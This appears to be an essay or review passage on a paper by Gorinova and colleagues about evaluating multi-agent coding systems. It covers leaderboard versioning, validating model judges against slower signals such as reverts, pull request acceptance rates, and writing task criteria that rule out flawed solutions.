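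Companies increasingly run agents inside a larger development system that breaks goals into tasks, hands them to several agents, tests the results and sends them back for revision. In NS2, a system built by Gorinova and colleagues, one agent splits a requested feature into smaller jobs, others write the code, and further agents review it and assess the quality of the tests. The paper's main argument is that a benchmark that gives a single agent one attempt at a ready-made task leaves out most of this process and can't show whether a failure came from the model, its instructions, a missing test or a poor division of the work.

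They propose that leaderboards record the versions of the model, agent program, environment and tasks, and that each entry include at least one run in which a component other than the model is changed. They also want components such as the instructions or the reviewing agents to be measured separately, and tests to accept several valid designs. Artificial Analysis already lists each combination of agent program and settings as its own entry, and FrontierCode has adapted its tests in an attempt to accept several designs.

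Gorinova and colleagues agree that end-to-end scores are necessary, and they expect the objection that only the final result matters to users. But they compare these scores to integration tests, which check a whole program and which developers use alongside tests of its parts. They also expect complaints about the cost. They reply that choosing systems based on misleading scores costs more, which is plausible, but they give no figures. All of them work for Tessl, whose tools for coding agents would look more valuable if buyers focused less on the model.

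Gorinova and colleagues' account of feedback suggests a better way to validate model judges. Tests and linters respond within minutes but check little, while reviews take longer and cover more. The signals closest to what a company wants, such as whether users report faults or developers later undo a change, take days or weeks, and it is often unclear which change caused them. Gorinova and colleagues argue that the quicker signals are useful when they predict or improve the slower ones. By this standard, a model judge's maintainability ratings should predict which changes will need fewer repairs, whether or not they match a particular reviewer's ratings.

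The slow signals have their own distortions. The paper cites a study of 456,000 pull requests by agents, in which projects accepted between 35% and 64% of them, and contrasts this with scores above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. But projects also turn down working code because they don't want the feature or have no time to review it. The acceptance rate therefore depends on the person who submitted the pull request and the project's workload as well as on the agent.

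Gorinova and colleagues consider the hardest problem to be specifying what a system should achieve without prescribing how. In the `LOG_WARNING()` task, a criterion that required the maintainer's exact line of code would reject equally good alternatives, while a test of the output accepts the flawed version. The criterion "The whole warning must go through the helper" rules out the flaw and leaves the agent free to choose how to write the rest. Finding that wording took someone who knew the project, and each of thousands of other tasks would need its own criterion.
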